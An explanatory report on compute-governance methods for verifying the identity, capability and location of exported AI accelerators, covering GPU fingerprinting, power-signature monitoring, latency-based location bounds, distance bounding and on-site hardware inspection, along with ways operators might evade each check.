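*DRAWNAPART*, a privacy study by Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022), applied the idea to nominally identical GPUs. It tested whether a website could track a visitor by the graphics chip in their computer. The study's web page had the GPU draw several points at once, with a much slower calculation for one point than for the rest. The time to draw the whole set then depended mainly on the part of the chip that handled the slow point. By moving the slow calculation from point to point, the page built a list of the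 different parts' speeds.

In the laboratory, GPU timings improved recognition among sets of devices with the same hardware and software. The researchers then collected almost 371,000 fingerprints from over 2,500 volunteers' devices. Adding the timings to an existing tracking method increased the typical time it could follow a device by up to 67%.

This shows that the differences are measurable even though a web page has little control over the GPU and other programs may be using it. It doesn't show that timings alone could identify one device in a large fleet, because the 2,500 devices had 1,605 different GPU configurations and the tracking method also used details such as the browser version and screen size. An inspector of H200s would not have these extra clues, because every chip has the same design and may be running the same software.

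### Fingerprints from a race to a counter

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested a fingerprint on data-centre accelerators. They want it to replace the secret key in location checks, because someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. Their program makes the chip's processing blocks race each other, an approach that Hohentanner and colleagues had used to fingerprint GPUs in 2025. It works as follows:

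1. The inspector sends a seed, a number that fixes all the program's seemingly random choices.
2. The chip warms up, and then runs the program on all its processing blocks at once.
3. In each round, the seed selects one thread in each block, a thread being one of the many strands of a program that a GPU runs in parallel. The seed also gives each selected thread a short delay.
4. The selected threads race to read a shared counter and add one to it. Each thread records the number it read, which shows its place in the order of arrival.
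5. The program repeats this for many rounds, and now and then makes all the blocks wait for one another.
6. The recorded numbers, joined together, are the fingerprint.

The seed changes which racers take part and when they start, while the chip's own small delays influence which one wins. To compare two fingerprints, Tee and Happel subtract them number by number and add up the differences, ignoring the signs. If one chip recorded 3, 1, 2 and another 2, 1, 3, the distance between them would be 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Two runs on the same chip also differ a little, so the method works only if the distances between runs on the same chip are smaller than the distances between chips.

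They rented 24 H200s from a cloud company and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the stored record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They repeated this with different choices of runs.

With a single run, the closest stored fingerprint belonged to the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). The better match from each pair of runs was the right chip every time (98.5% to 100%). The second interval is about what 240 independent tests without an error would give, but the pairs were not fully independent because they came from only 24 chips and two seeds, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

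In a smaller test with eight of the GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints. If the fingerprints were too similar, an operator could answer a new seed with an old fingerprint.

### Registering fingerprints before sale

In Tee and Happel's scheme, somebody runs the program on each chip with many seeds before sale and records the results. After the sale, the inspector sends one of those seeds and compares the answer with the record. Each seed can be used only once, because otherwise the operator could save the chip's answer, divert the chip, and replay that answer when the seed was reused.

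A signed nonce is easier to manage than a fingerprint, because the inspector can use the public key to check the signature on any new nonce. A fingerprint has no public key, and only the chip can produce the answer to a new seed, so the inspector is limited to seeds registered in advance. Registering one seed takes eight runs of 2.9 seconds, or about 23 seconds. Checking a chip with a new seed every week for five years would need 260 seeds, which would take about 1.7 hours to register before the chip left the factory.

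The inspector must also keep the unused seeds secret. An operator who knew them could run them all on the real chip, store the answers and then sell the chip. Guessing would be impractical if the seeds were random 32-bit numbers, because a single chip would take almost 400 years to run every possible seed once.

Chips already in use were not fingerprinted before they were sold. An inspector could register their fingerprints during a visit, but would first have to confirm that each chip was genuine to avoid registering a decoy.

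### Known chips and unknown impostors

Picking the closest of 24 known chips is easier than rejecting an unknown one. One of the 24 will always be the closest match, even if the chip under test is not among them, so a program that only looked for the closest match would misidentify an unknown chip as a known one.

The number of chips compared also matters. Suppose each other H200 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a chip's fingerprint better than that chip's own record does. The closest match would be right 99.8% of the time when there are 23 other chips, but with a million others, about 100 would match better than the right one. A perfect score on 24 chips therefore doesn't show whether the fingerprint would be useful for searching a national register.

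The operator claims that the chip is a particular entry in the register, so the inspector can compare the chip's answer with that entry alone, without searching the rest, and accept the chip if the distance is below a limit. The limit is hard to choose because, as Tee and Happel note, fingerprints from the same chip occasionally vary a lot. A strict limit would reject some genuine chips, and a loose one would accept some impostors. Tee and Happel don't propose a limit or give error rates for this kind of test.

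Their data could give only a rough idea of those rates. Twenty-four chips make 276 pairs. Even if every pair had been clearly distinct and the pairs were treated as independent, the inspector could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.1% of pairs look alike. False alarms would also be a problem. If 1.2% of genuine chips failed a single run, as in the closest-match test, a fleet of 10,000 would produce 120 false alarms.

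An operator gains little by substituting an unrecorded H200 for a recorded one, so a more likely decoy is a recorded chip that answers for another chip as well as itself. If chip A has a copy of chip B's key, its signatures for B are valid, but its fingerprint should not match B's record. Because A is also on the register, the inspector can check whether the fingerprint matches A's record better. The test on 24 known chips is closest to this case, and its result is encouraging.

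A relay decoy would still pass, and the 2.9-second run makes its extra delay hard to notice.

#### Heat, restarts and simulation

Tee and Happel leave open whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts and changes in temperature. An H200 might be flown to a different climate and then run hot for years. They suggest recording fingerprints under a range of conditions or correcting for the changes, but either would require measurements over a much longer period than their test. If fingerprints drifted a lot, the limit for a match would have to be looser, and more impostors would pass.

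Tee and Happel also leave open whether an operator could predict the result of the race. Before diverting a chip, an operator could collect as many of its answers as time allowed and try to build a software model to predict its answers to new seeds. The difficulty of this is hard to estimate, because Tee and Happel improved their program by trial and error, without understanding in detail what inside the chip decides the winner. This gap in understanding makes the fingerprint difficult to simulate today, but it also prevents them from showing that simulation is impossible. They call for repeated attempts to break the fingerprint, preferably with help from people who know the chip's internal design.

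The proposed response to this risk is to develop many different fingerprinting programs and hold some in reserve. An operator who had learned to simulate all the known programs and had removed the real chip could still face a new program at the next check, without the real chip to run it on. This is a reasonable deterrent, but it adds work before sale, because every reserve program has to run on every chip while the maker or the inspector still controls it. Otherwise there is no record to compare with. Each program also stops being secret the first time it runs on the operator's machine.

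### What supply current reveals about a chip

The electric current an accelerator draws varies with the steps of its calculation. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used this variation to check whether one H200 NVL, the card version of the H200, was doing the work its operator had declared. A sensor clamped around the card's power cable measured the current about 200,000 times a second. The recordings cover 23.4 hours, during which the card trained a small language model, used it to answer requests or sat idle.

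The detection program learned only from recordings of permitted work (reading requests, writing answers and idling) and flagged anything that looked different. Kimpson then disguised forbidden training in five ways, for example by alternating it with permitted work, disturbing its timing or lowering the card's power limit. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, whatever the disguise.

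In a continuous test, the detector caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within 3 seconds, although the alarm was already on when 47 of them began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The card was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the test provides little evidence of how often a busy card would cause false alarms.

The recordings of permitted work have to be complete and come from several sessions. With a reference recorded from a single run, the program flagged 29% of the same kind of permitted work on other days. The operator could also corrupt the reference by training while the inspector was recording. When Kimpson added training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, a share of about 5% was enough to make the program miss one kind of hidden training completely, with no extra false alarms.

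None of this tests the chip's identity, because all the recordings came from one card and can't show whether a second H200 would have produced the same signature. A match is evidence that hardware on that cable is drawing current as the H200 did when it performed the declared work, so another H200 might pass. An empty shell would fail, and a weaker chip probably would too, since it would go through the steps of the calculation at a different pace.

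Using these signatures to check what work a chip is doing also conflicts with using them to identify the chip. In one proposal that Kimpson describes, the inspector would record the signatures of permitted work on their own chips and compare them with signatures from the operator's chips. This works only if different chips of the same model produce similar signatures, and the more similar the signatures are, the less they help identify an individual chip. If each chip had a clearly different signature, the inspector could use it as a fingerprint, but would have to record it for every chip separately, as with the race. Running the same work on many H200s over several weeks would show whether their signatures are similar or clearly different.

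#### Average power

Average power alone cannot identify a chip, because very different behaviour can produce the same average. A chip that spends half its time at 600 watts and half at 200 averages 400 watts, and so does a chip or an electric heater that draws a steady 400.

The same chip's average power draw also varies with the operator's power limit and the numbers in the matrices, as it does in the matrix challenge. An inspector who expected a fixed figure would therefore reject genuine chips and accept other devices set to draw that amount.

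Kimpson's sensor responds only to changes in current, so it could not have measured a steady flow, and his program used the pattern of those changes over time and ignored their size. His results therefore did not depend on the average, which is why lowering the power limit did not hide the training. An inspector can still measure total power on site to check whether a building is using far too little electricity for the chips on its register, but can't determine from that measurement which chips are using it.

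## When the real chip answers from somewhere else

A relay decoy passes every test of identity and capability, because it forwards them to the genuine chip. Only the place is wrong.

Forwarding takes time, however, and the operator can't reduce that time below a physical limit. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The question has to travel out and the answer has to travel back, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km of distance. If a reply arrives after *T* milliseconds, and the chip needs at least *p* milliseconds to produce it, the chip is within

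*d* = 100 × (*T* − *p*) km

of the inspector's clock. For example, a reply after 5 milliseconds from a chip that needs at least 1 puts the chip within 400 km.

A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may come from a nearby chip on a congested network. An inspector should therefore treat a slow reply as a failure to prove the chip's location, not as proof that the chip was diverted.

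### Landmark servers

In 2024 Brass and Aarne applied this idea to AI chips in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Their scheme uses landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places:

1. A landmark sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply.
2. The landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance, which gives a circle on the map.
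3. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

An export inspector may need only one circle if it excludes every restricted country. In the report's example, a message takes about 4.7 milliseconds to travel one way between a data centre in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka, so the chip is within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. A message from a chip diverted to Shanghai would take about 24 milliseconds, giving a circle with a radius of 4,848 km. That circle includes much of China, so the inspector would have to investigate.

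The IAPS report puts the accuracy of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the landmarks. The most accurate results come from software that estimates the most likely location from typical internet delays. These delays can be misleading, since the report gives average round trips from Seoul of about 356 milliseconds to Shanghai and 349 milliseconds to Bratislava, which is around nine times as far away.

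Such estimates also assume that the operator has no private network much faster than the public internet. An operator who leases unused fibre can break that assumption and make a chip seem closer than it is. The simple circle is more robust, because private fibre cannot bring the delay below the physical limit for fibre. Radio and laser links could, since their signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond. Allowing for them would expand the Tokyo circle to about 1,400 km, just far enough to reach Shanghai. A landmark in Tokyo itself would solve the problem.

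The check costs an honest operator very little, because the chip only has to sign a short message. The landmark servers cost more. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives a matching total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It adds that the method can't track a chip until someone installs it and connects it to a network. The method therefore can't track chips still in boxes, such as those the New York dummies allegedly replaced.

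A real chip could also be hidden inside the circle, which matters most near borders. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a relay between them could add as little as a millisecond.

### Trials since 2025

The measurement worked on real networks in the published trials, but no trial tested it against a determined operator. According to Transformer, a demonstration on Nvidia H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call this prototype "rudimentary". Reuters reported, according to The Decoder, that the delay-based estimates from Nvidia's own tool are about as accurate as those from other internet-based location services.

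For *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented GPUs and checked where the provider's servers were. A server in Bulgaria timed its connections to 30 distant landmarks. The tightest limit put it within 3,168 km of a landmark, and the results couldn't rule out Reykjavik. For a server with a B200, they instead had 169 measurement devices around the world time their connections to it. They discarded one device's result because its delay was impossibly short, probably because its registered location was wrong. The rest placed the server within 44 km of its claimed site and ruled out all 11 false locations. The closest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 79 km. For a V100 with no landmark so near, the result was 270 km.

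These distances apply to the server and not necessarily to the GPU. The timed messages went to an open network port, which the server can answer without the GPU. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that timing alone is vulnerable to relays, and argue that a fingerprint of the GPU solves this problem. But one fingerprint measurement takes about 2.5 seconds, and they timed the network separately. A server at the claimed site could have answered the timed messages while a GPU elsewhere produced the fingerprint.

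### Slack in the time limit

Even without a relay, a chip's reply time varies, so the inspector has to set the time limit above the slowest normal reply. A relay can use the time between the fastest possible reply and that limit to forward messages.

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) calculated this slack for a chip with a 5G radio in its package, which answers through a base station at the approved site. In a simulation of ordinary 5G, the limit was 39.28 milliseconds above the fastest reply, enough to hide a relay of 3,928 km. A version of 5G designed for short delays reduced the slack to 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 km. With that version, the inspector rejected 27% of replies relayed 150 km and all of those relayed 300 km. The simulated base station served one chip and had no other traffic, so the check might work less well in a busy data centre.

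Repeating the test exposes shorter relays. Rajaraman and colleagues set the limit so that about one in a thousand honest replies arrives too late, and flag a chip when at least 9 of its last 1,000 replies are late. This rule flagged none of 20 honest chips and all 20 chips behind a 100 km relay, but only 14 of 20 behind a 50 km relay. They also show that permanently locking a chip after one late reply would have disabled 11 of the 20 honest chips within 1,000 rounds, so their design instead pauses the chip until it next passes. A broken radio link would still stop an honest operator's paid work.

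A long computation leaves far more slack in the timing than a network does. In Tee and Happel's scheme, the response time includes the whole 2.9-second fingerprint run. They warn that an operator who speeds up the run, for example by overclocking the chip, can use the time saved to keep the chip farther away. Finishing 1% faster saves 29 milliseconds, which is enough to hide about 2,900 km.

| Source of slack | Slack | Distance it can hide |
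|---|---|---|
| Simulated low-delay 5G | 2.60 ms | 260 km |
| Fingerprint run finished 1% faster | 29 ms | 2,900 km |
| Simulated ordinary 5G | 39.28 ms | 3,928 km |
| Matrix challenge: 12 s limit, 10.2 s typical | 1,800 ms | Anywhere on Earth |

No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so 200 milliseconds of slack in the time limit is enough for the real chip to answer from anywhere. That is 7% of the time the fingerprint run takes and 2% of the time for the matrix challenge. Genuine chips of the same model can differ in run time by more than that, so tightening the limit on total time would reject some genuine chips before it caught a relay.

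### A short exchange joined to a long computation

The inspector can get around this by measuring distance in a separate exchange that requires almost no computation. Even signing takes some time. A forum post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, puts it at probably under a millisecond, but a millisecond is worth 100 km. The signature can come after the clock has stopped:

1. The chip picks a secret random number *m* and sends the inspector its hash.
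2. The inspector sends a nonce *n* and starts the clock.
3. The chip combines *n* and *m* bit by bit and returns the result. This is one of the simplest operations a chip can do.
4. The inspector stops the clock. The chip then reveals *m* and signs both numbers, and the inspector checks them against the hash and the timed reply.

This is a simplified form of distance bounding, which the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum published in 1993. A relay at the site can't answer early because it doesn't know *m*. If the relay got *m* early by sending the chip a different nonce, the chip would sign that nonce and the check would fail. The chip must use each *m* only once.

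The exchange shows where *m* is and the long computation shows what some accelerator can do, but together they don't show that *m* and the accelerator are in the same place. If a removable security module holds *m*, the operator can leave the module at the site and run the computation on an accelerator abroad. The inspector therefore has to secure the connection between the module and the accelerator.

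One approach is to make the parts hard to separate. Rajaraman and colleagues put the radio, the key and the accelerator in one package, because an operator who can lengthen a connection between them can more easily relay answers from a chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a tamper-proof enclosure around the accelerator and a separate secure processor would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

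The inspector can also build the join into the computation by splitting the work into many short rounds. Suppose that in the matrix challenge the chip needs both the previous product and a new nonce for each pair of matrices, and the inspector sends that nonce only after receiving the previous product's hash. A relay then adds its delay to every round, regardless of which device at the site holds the key.

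With the original 100 products, the 1.8 seconds of slack come to 18 milliseconds per round, so the real chip could still be up to about 1,800 km away. Smaller matrices lower this limit. An H100 multiplies two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in about 1.6 milliseconds, and 6,400 of these products add up to the same work as before. The slack is then about 0.29 milliseconds per round, which allows a distance of about 29 km. Even an H100 running at its theoretical peak would have to be within about 76 km.

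These figures are calculated, and smaller matrix products carry more overhead, so the inspector would have to measure a new time limit on genuine chips. The inspector's device would also have to be in the building, because a landmark 1,000 km away would add 64 seconds of waiting over 6,400 rounds. An honest operator would spend about as long on this test as on the ordinary matrix challenge, but would also have to make room for the device. A chip in the next street would still pass, since one kilometre adds only a hundredth of a millisecond to each round.

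### Asking every chip at once

One chip may answer for several recorded chips if it holds copies of their keys. Distance limits don't expose this when the chip is in the right building, but the inspector can by giving every recorded chip a demanding task at the same time.

If several questions arrive together, a chip that finishes a task in *t* seconds can work through them one after another until the time limit *L* expires, so it covers *k* = *L*/*t* entries, rounded down. With the 12-second limit, an H100 covers one entry and a B200 covers two.

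If the inspector waits for each answer before asking the next question, a chip's speed hardly matters, because even one that only just meets the limit can cover any number of entries. The table shows how many chips an operator would need to cover 1,000 entries.

| Questions arrive | H100s needed | B200s needed | Duration of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 12 seconds | 1 | 1 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
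| One every second | 11 | 5 | About 17 minutes |
| All together | 1,000 | 500 | 12 seconds |

The task has to take a long time compared with the slack in the time limit. If the inspector asked only for signatures, which take 1 millisecond each, and allowed 10 milliseconds for a reply, one device with copied keys could answer for ten entries even if the inspector sent all the questions at once.

The start times don't have to match exactly. An H100 at its theoretical peak needs 14.2 seconds to answer two questions, so it fails if the second question comes less than 2.2 seconds after the first. An inspector can easily send them that close together over an ordinary network. The test should cover every site on the register, because otherwise chips at an untested site could answer for missing ones elsewhere.

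An honest operator loses more chip time to the interruption than to the test itself. Twelve seconds on 10,000 chips is 33 chip-hours, but if stopping and restarting the paid work takes ten minutes, the loss is about 1,700 chip-hours, and all customers lose service at the same time. Starting 10,000 H100s together could also raise a site's power demand by up to 7 megawatts. Spreading the starts over two seconds would make the increase more gradual without helping a shared chip pass the test.

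An operator can still fill the gaps with unrecorded chips, and one who owns none might rent them from a cloud company for a few minutes. If those chips are far away, the operator needs a relay to reach them, so the inspector should combine simultaneous questions with a distance limit.

### Cutting the outside connections

An inspector on site can also make a distant chip unreachable by disconnecting the machines under test:

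1. The operator pauses the work on a group of accelerators.
2. The inspector has every network cable out of the group unplugged, including those to other parts of the building.
3. The inspector connects the accelerators to a host computer that the inspector brought, so that the operator's software can't send the task elsewhere.
4. The inspector runs the identity, speed and memory tests on the whole group at once.

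The host computer matters because the operator's server sits between the inspector and the accelerator and may have its own network connections. Replacing the server is easiest when the chips are on cards, which fit ordinary server slots, and harder when they are modules that share a board. Starting the operator's server from the inspector's own disk would be quicker, but the inspector would then have to trust the server's firmware.

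Unplugging the visible cables does not remove any hidden connections, and a relay needs very little capacity. In the matrix challenge, the question can be as short as 16 bytes and the answer is 32 bytes. A hidden link of one kilobit per second could carry both in under 0.4 seconds, well within the 1.8 seconds of slack.

The memory test is much harder to relay to a distant chip if the inspector supplies the data. If the inspector unplugs the cables and then loads 130 GB into an H200, the distant chip would need the same data, which would take more than seven hours to send over a hidden link of 40 megabits per second. The inspector should therefore include this test even when memory size is not in doubt.

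If the inspector tests one group at a time, the rest of the site can keep working. But each group is offline for the whole test, plus the time it takes to change the host computers and restore the connections. The operator can also move chips from a tested group to an untested one, unless the inspector seals the tested machines or compares their identities afterwards.

### Recording the traffic instead

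Some sites can't go offline, so an inspector might prefer to monitor their connections. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a gateway device for this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, 2026). It hashes all data entering or leaving a cluster and gives the inspector only the hashes. The inspector can later demand the original data for chosen hashes, and a secure facility checks the data without showing it to the inspector.

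The proposal is meant to reveal undeclared computing, but its record could also help expose a relay. If a site's accelerators are elsewhere, their work has to cross the gateway, and the operator would have to account for that traffic.

A single test question is too small to find by monitoring a working site's traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token an AI model writes, because small variations in its output are hard to verify. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that comes to about 40 megabits per second, and the matrix challenge needs only 384 bits in total. Monitoring a working site is therefore weaker than disconnecting it, unless the operator stops all other traffic during the test.

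The gateway also affects distance measurements. It holds data packets and releases them on a schedule so that an operator can't hide messages in their timing. This can shift the timing by 10 to 100 milliseconds, so a landmark outside the gateway would have to allow for 1,000 to 10,000 km of extra distance. The inspector should therefore put the clock inside the gateway, where the schedule would delay a relay because the question and the answer would both have to pass through it.

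Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they haven't yet tested the full design. An honest operator would have to store the original data for as long as the inspector might ask for it and accept the added delay on all traffic.

The design also assumes that every connection passes through the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues list radio signals, power lines and heat as other possible channels, and leave the physical monitoring of the building to others. If the inspector missed a cable connecting the test group to a real chip in the next room, neither the gateway nor an isolated test would reveal that chip. Someone would have to trace the cables and open the machines to find it.

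## Inspecting the hardware on site

An inspector on site can trace cables, open machines and examine the silicon. The more invasive checks take longer and are more likely to damage the equipment, so the inspector should start with the quick checks and use each slower one on fewer machines.

### A visit in seven steps

The inspector brings the register, a host computer, power meters and measurements from reference chips.

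1. The inspector counts the servers and reads their labels.
2. The inspector cuts a group of servers off from the network, connects the host computer, switches the machines on and reads each accelerator's signed identity.
3. The inspector runs the speed and memory challenges on the whole group at once, and meters its electricity and cooling.
4. A technician opens a server. The inspector looks for missing accelerators, extra network cards and cables that lead elsewhere.
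5. The technician removes the heat sink, the block of metal that carries heat away from an accelerator. The inspector measures and photographs the package underneath.
6. The inspector takes an image of the inside of the chip.
7. A laboratory cuts open a few chips.

The technician should be the operator's own. An accident is less likely to end in a dispute if the inspector only watches.

The times below are rough planning figures for eight-chip H100 servers. For each step, the last column lists the decoys that could pass it and all the earlier steps.

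| Step | Rough time | Damage | Decoys that can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Labels | 2 minutes per server | None | All six |
| 2. Signed identity | 20 minutes per group | Lost paid work | Copied key; relay with a hidden link; shared chip with copied keys; borrowed chip |
| 3. Metered challenges | 15 minutes per group | Lost paid work | Copied key with equally capable hardware; relay with a hidden link and a matching electrical load; borrowed chip |
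| 4. Open server | 30 minutes per server | Small risk | The same, if the inspector misses the link |
| 5. Package | 1 hour per chip | Some risk to the chip | Copied key in a chip that looks the same; borrowed chip |
| 6. Image | 1 hour or more per chip | Little beyond step 5 | Copied key in a chip with the same circuits; borrowed chip |
| 7. Cutting | Days or weeks | Destroys the chip | The same |

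The dummies in the New York case could pass only the first step.

The main reason to open a server is to find connections and parts that should not be there. Opening it is less useful for identifying the chips. In an air-cooled H100 server, the inspector mostly sees eight large heat sinks, which look the same whatever is underneath.

Inspecting the chip package can reveal that a copied key is in different hardware. A B200 with two copied H100 keys can answer for two H100s within the time limit, but an inspector who removes its heat sink can see that it isn't an H100.

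A genuine chip borrowed for the visit passes every step of the inspection, so the inspector has to leave seals or cameras behind or follow up with remote checks at unannounced times.

The inspector should also keep a tested machine in sight until the last step is over. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes the general problem as a gap between the time of check and the time of use. If an owner posts a chip to a laboratory, neither of them can be sure that the chip that arrived is the one that was sent.

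### Electricity and heat

Nvidia rates one H100 module at up to 700 watts, so eight draw up to 5.6 kilowatts. The rest of the server, including its processors, fans and network equipment, needs nearly as much again. Scher and Thiergart, citing Nvidia's data sheet for its own eight-chip server, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is 10.4 kilowatts for every eight.

One proposed check compares a data centre's expected power draw with its actual draw to look for undeclared chips. This is difficult where old and new chips, or AI chips and other chips, share a building. For example, four H100s at 700 watts each and seven A100s at 400 watts each both draw 2.8 kilowatts, so a power reading can't distinguish the two groups, even though the A100s have only about 55% of the H100s' combined matrix speed.

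#### A load pattern that the inspector chooses

Power becomes better evidence when the inspector decides when the chips work:

1. The inspector fits a meter to the server's power cables and draws 20 random bits.
2. The test has 20 slots of 12 seconds. If the bit for a slot is 1, the inspector sends the accelerators a fresh matrix challenge. If it is 0, they stay idle.
3. The inspector checks that every answer is correct and that the power rises only in the slots with a challenge.

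The test takes four minutes. A load that did not respond to the questions would match the pattern by chance about once in a million attempts.

The size of each rise is also informative. Suppose an H100 draws 100 watts when idle and 600 more under full load. Putting all eight to work adds 4.8 kilowatts, or 4.2 if one is missing. Differences in temperature and power limits could hide a gap of that size. But if the inspector loads the accelerators one at a time, an empty position produces no rise. The meter has to be on the server's own supply, because a 600-watt rise would be lost in the normal fluctuations of a 10-megawatt building.

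Rises in a rack's power draw with each question link the correct answers to energy used in that rack. If a relay fetches the answers from another city, the rack's power stays flat unless something in it draws current at the same moments. A heater that switched on with each question would produce the same rises, so metering can't replace opening the server, where a heater is easy to find.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers ways for rival states to check each other's use of AI chips, including comparing a site's power signature with its declared work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while keeping the signature the same, and use the time saved for something else. They recommend research into whether this is possible. This problem matters less for a four-minute inventory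 test, because the inspector sets all the work and its deadline.

#### Heat as a second meter

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves as heat, so the inspector can check the server's measured power draw against the heat its cooling system removes. A server drawing 10.4 kilowatts heats about 0.57 cubic metres of air per second by 15 °C or, if it is water-cooled, a quarter of a litre of water per second by 10 °C. The inspector can calculate the heat from the flow rate of the air or water and its temperatures entering and leaving the server.

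If the rack gives off more heat than the metered electricity could produce, it has a power supply that the meter missed. If it gives off less, some of the electricity is going to equipment somewhere else. Baker and colleagues recommend a check like this, along with a search for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Measuring heat can't replace measuring the electrical pattern, because metal and water warm and cool too slowly to clearly show changes that last only a few seconds.

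Measuring power use in finer detail costs more. A few standard meters can cover a whole data centre, and a meter on each server's power supply can track how many hours the server's chips run. Precise readings for individual chips may require new parts between each chip and its power supply. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the level of detail as a trade-off between cost and error. They also want the operator to be able to examine a random sample of the meters, because a meter from a rival state might contain a spying device.

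### What the package shows

The processor die of an H100 is a single piece of silicon in the middle of the package, with memory stacks around it. The die has an area of 814 square millimetres (NVIDIA, 2022), which the inspector can check with a ruler or a photograph that includes a scale.

Die size distinguishes some chip models better than others. The A100's die has an area of 826 square millimetres, only 1.5% larger than the H100's 814. The B200 is much easier to recognise because its package holds two dies and eight memory stacks. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart and sells the results, describes the B200's total die area as nearly double that of Hopper, the H100's generation.

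#### Six positions, five working stacks

Counting memory stacks gives the wrong memory size for the 80 GB H100, because one of the six apparent stacks is a dummy. PC Perspective's *A Peek At The NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU* (2022), which relies on early photographs, describes six packages around the processor, five full of HBM and one for "yield/ structural support". HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* also counts five active stacks and one dummy, and describes the A100's memory layout as the same apart from speed.

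According to Nvidia's specifications, the full design has six memory stacks, but the 80 GB H100 uses five. Nvidia doesn't explain there what fills the sixth position, so that part of the account depends on press reports. It could be plain silicon that keeps the package flat, or an unused memory stack.

| Accelerator | Processor dies | Stack positions | Working stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
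| H100, 80 GB | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Grace Hopper, 96 GB | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| H200, 141 GB | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| B200 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The teardown in TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* found six 16 GB stacks in the Grace Hopper package. An inspector who counted six stacks on an H100 and assumed 16 GB each would expect 96 GB and might reject a genuine chip. The memory test prevents this mistake and the more serious one of accepting an H100 as an H200 because both have six stack positions.

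#### Circuits that are present but switched off

The die can also mislead an inspector, because different products can share it. Nvidia's full design has 144 processing blocks. The H100 module uses 132 of them and the H100 card 114, but both contain the same 814-square-millimetre die. Few dies that large are free of defects, so chipmakers switch off some blocks to sell the imperfect ones. The H20, a cut-down H100, probably looks much the same. An inspector can therefore tell from the package that a chip belongs to the H100's generation, but still needs the matrix challenge to find out how much of it works.

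Markings are even weaker evidence. After a batch of microSD memory cards failed, Huang dissolved the plastic of a set of cards that were all ostensibly the same Kingston 2 GB product, and found that the chips inside varied widely. He notes in a later post, *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* (2024), that factories still identify components mainly by their printed markings and finish, and that counterfeiters often reveal themselves by using the wrong typeface. An inspector should photograph the markings because a mistake in them is useful evidence, although correct markings prove very little.

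The package's dimensions are somewhat better evidence, because an imitation would need a matching circuit board and heat sink. TechInsights lists the Grace Hopper accelerator at 58.4 by 55.2 by 5.48 millimetres. Once the heat sink is off, the inspector can compare the chip's dimensions with those of a reference chip in a minute or two.

### Looking through the silicon

To see more without breaking the chip, the inspector needs radiation that passes through it. Ordinary X-rays show metal well but pass through silicon almost unaffected. According to Huang, they can reveal the size of a die and the wires and solder around it, but little about the pattern of its transistors.

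X-ray imaging is detailed enough to check the layout of an accelerator's package. Good inspection machines can resolve about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre), and the solder bumps under a memory stack are tens of micrometres apart. An X-ray might also show whether the H100's sixth position holds a real memory stack, which has thousands of metal connections running up through it, or a plain block of silicon, which has none.

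#### Infrared imaging

Huang, an engineer who designs open hardware, developed a cheap way to see the circuits themselves. Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent to infrared at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. Ordinary camera sensors still respond weakly in that range once someone removes the filter that normally blocks infrared. His method, called IRIS (short for "Infra-Red, In Situ"), works as follows:

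1. An infrared lamp shines on the back of the chip, the side that faces away from the circuit board.
2. The light passes through the silicon and reflects off the lowest layer of metal, next to the transistors.
3. A camera on a microscope records the reflection. The signal is about 100 times weaker than with visible light, so each exposure takes several seconds.

IRIS inspects a chip without damaging it or removing it from its board. It works only if the back of the silicon is bare, as it is in many modern packages. Photographs of the H100 show its die exposed in the middle of the package, so an inspector could probably use IRIS after removing the heat sink and cleaning the surface.

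The images in Huang's paper have pixels 1.13 to 1.86 micrometres wide, close to the limit set by the light's wavelength. The H100 has about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, so each pixel would cover roughly 125 to 340 of them. The inspector could see the outlines of memory blocks and processor cores, but not single transistors or the logic gates they form.

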